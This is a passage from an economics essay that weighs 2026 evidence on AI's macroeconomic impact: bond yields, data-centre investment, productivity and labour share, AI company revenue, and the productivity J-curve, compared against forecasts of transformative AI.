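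In the standard model, these falls in yields would mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the chance of an extreme outcome. Thirty such reductions in growth would add up to 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. Good news about AI may make shareholders richer while people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out, or it may send more money to wealthy people who save a lot of it. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also reject the idea that the falls must be bad news about growth. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors accept a lower yield. The study suggests that investors take AI seriously, but it can't show what they expect AI to do.

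The real yield on ten-year American bonds has since risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.89% on 19 November 2026, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). If the entire rise reflected the extreme outcomes in the calculation above, it would imply that investors see about a 12% chance of those outcomes within ten years. Some of the rise has more ordinary causes. Morningstar's *What’s Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes much of this year's increase to a strong economy, including heavy spending on AI when there is little spare capacity. A later *US-Anleihen* article quotes Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US central bank, as saying that the AI build-out is pushing up demand and inflation. Companies are also starting to borrow to fund the build-out, which adds to the supply of bonds.

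Two-year yields rose by 1.17 percentage points this year, while 30-year yields rose by only 0.49. Short-term yields usually rise more than long-term yields when investors expect the central bank to raise rates to fight inflation, so this year's increase is weak evidence that investors have come to expect transformative AI. Rates are still far below what a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would imply.

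### Building data centres and using AI

Hanania asks, "Where is the growth?" The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios (November 2026), but much of the upward revision to that figure reflected investment in AI.

A data centre adds to GDP while companies are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. If spending on data centres rises from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year, it adds one percentage point to growth, minus the cost of imported chips and other equipment. If it then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing the following year, and if it falls back to 2%, it subtracts a point. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy* puts spending on the build-out at $2 trillion since 2023 and forecasts that it will soon reach 3–5% of American GDP. At that size, a switch from rising to falling spending could affect next year's growth more than any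 use of AI.

The benefits of AI should appear mainly in productivity. Output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). This growth rate is closest to what the surveyed economists expected if AI progress was slow, even though progress in 2026 has been fast.

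Labour's share of income has fallen. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929, International Business Times reported in December. AI could reduce this share by replacing workers, but the AI build-out can also reduce it by bringing chipmakers enormous profits without replacing any workers. The share had also been declining for decades before ChatGPT, so one record low is not enough to identify the cause. Morningstar wrote in October that companies had not yet made the job cuts they would need to earn a return on their AI spending.

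AI companies' revenue is more direct evidence that customers find the technology useful. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in revenue, equivalent to only about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, but that gain would have to be many times larger than the revenue to stand out in national statistics.

The share of work hours in which people use AI supports the same conclusion. If AI assisted 5.7% of work hours and reduced the labour needed for that work by 27%, as in the experiments Acemoglu used, it would save about 1.5% of all labour. Over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss because productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next. The surveyed economists expected AI to assist 10% of work hours in 2030,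 or 24% if progress is rapid.

### What the modest effects imply

One common explanation for the delay is the *productivity J-curve*, described by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. To benefit from a new technology, companies first have to redesign their work and train their staff, and most of this effort is not counted as investment in economic statistics. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI for a year. It sells 10% less while paying for the same number of hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although it has created something valuable. Once the new system works and the ten return to their jobs, measured productivity rises above its old level. The dip and rise form a J on a graph.

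The J-curve is a plausible reason to expect larger gains later, but it may not explain much of the record so far. Narayanan said in July that organisations had not really started to adapt. If he is right, few companies have begun to reorganise, and the dip that reorganising causes is still ahead. Proponents of the J-curve can also use it to explain away any disappointing figure unless they say when the rise should begin.

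The modest effects so far are weak evidence against transformative AI, because many people who expect it did not expect it to show up in the 2026 statistics. In *AI 2027*, AI companies spend these years mainly on speeding up their own research. Bayesian Investor expects growth of 30% by 2040, and Alexander allows for years between AI being able to do most office work and actually doing it. Suppose someone who expects a transformation had put the chance of productivity growth below 3% this year at 80%, and a sceptic had put it at 97%. By the likelihood rule, growth below 3% would move even odds between them only to about 45–55 in the sceptic's favour.

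The data fit less well with forecasts that the transformation is already under way. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, income per person grows by 4.2% a year from the start of the simulation, about twice the current growth of output per hour. But the data don't favor Acemoglu's figure over the higher ones either, because an extra 0.07 or 0.6 percentage points a year would be hard to detect after three years.

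The forecasts should become easier to tell apart by 2030. If AI progress is rapid, the surveyed economists expect output per hour to be growing by 3.2% a year by then, while in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario the economy is growing by more than 6%. Productivity outside the industries that build and supply data centres will be the most informative figure, because chip purchases alone can't raise it.
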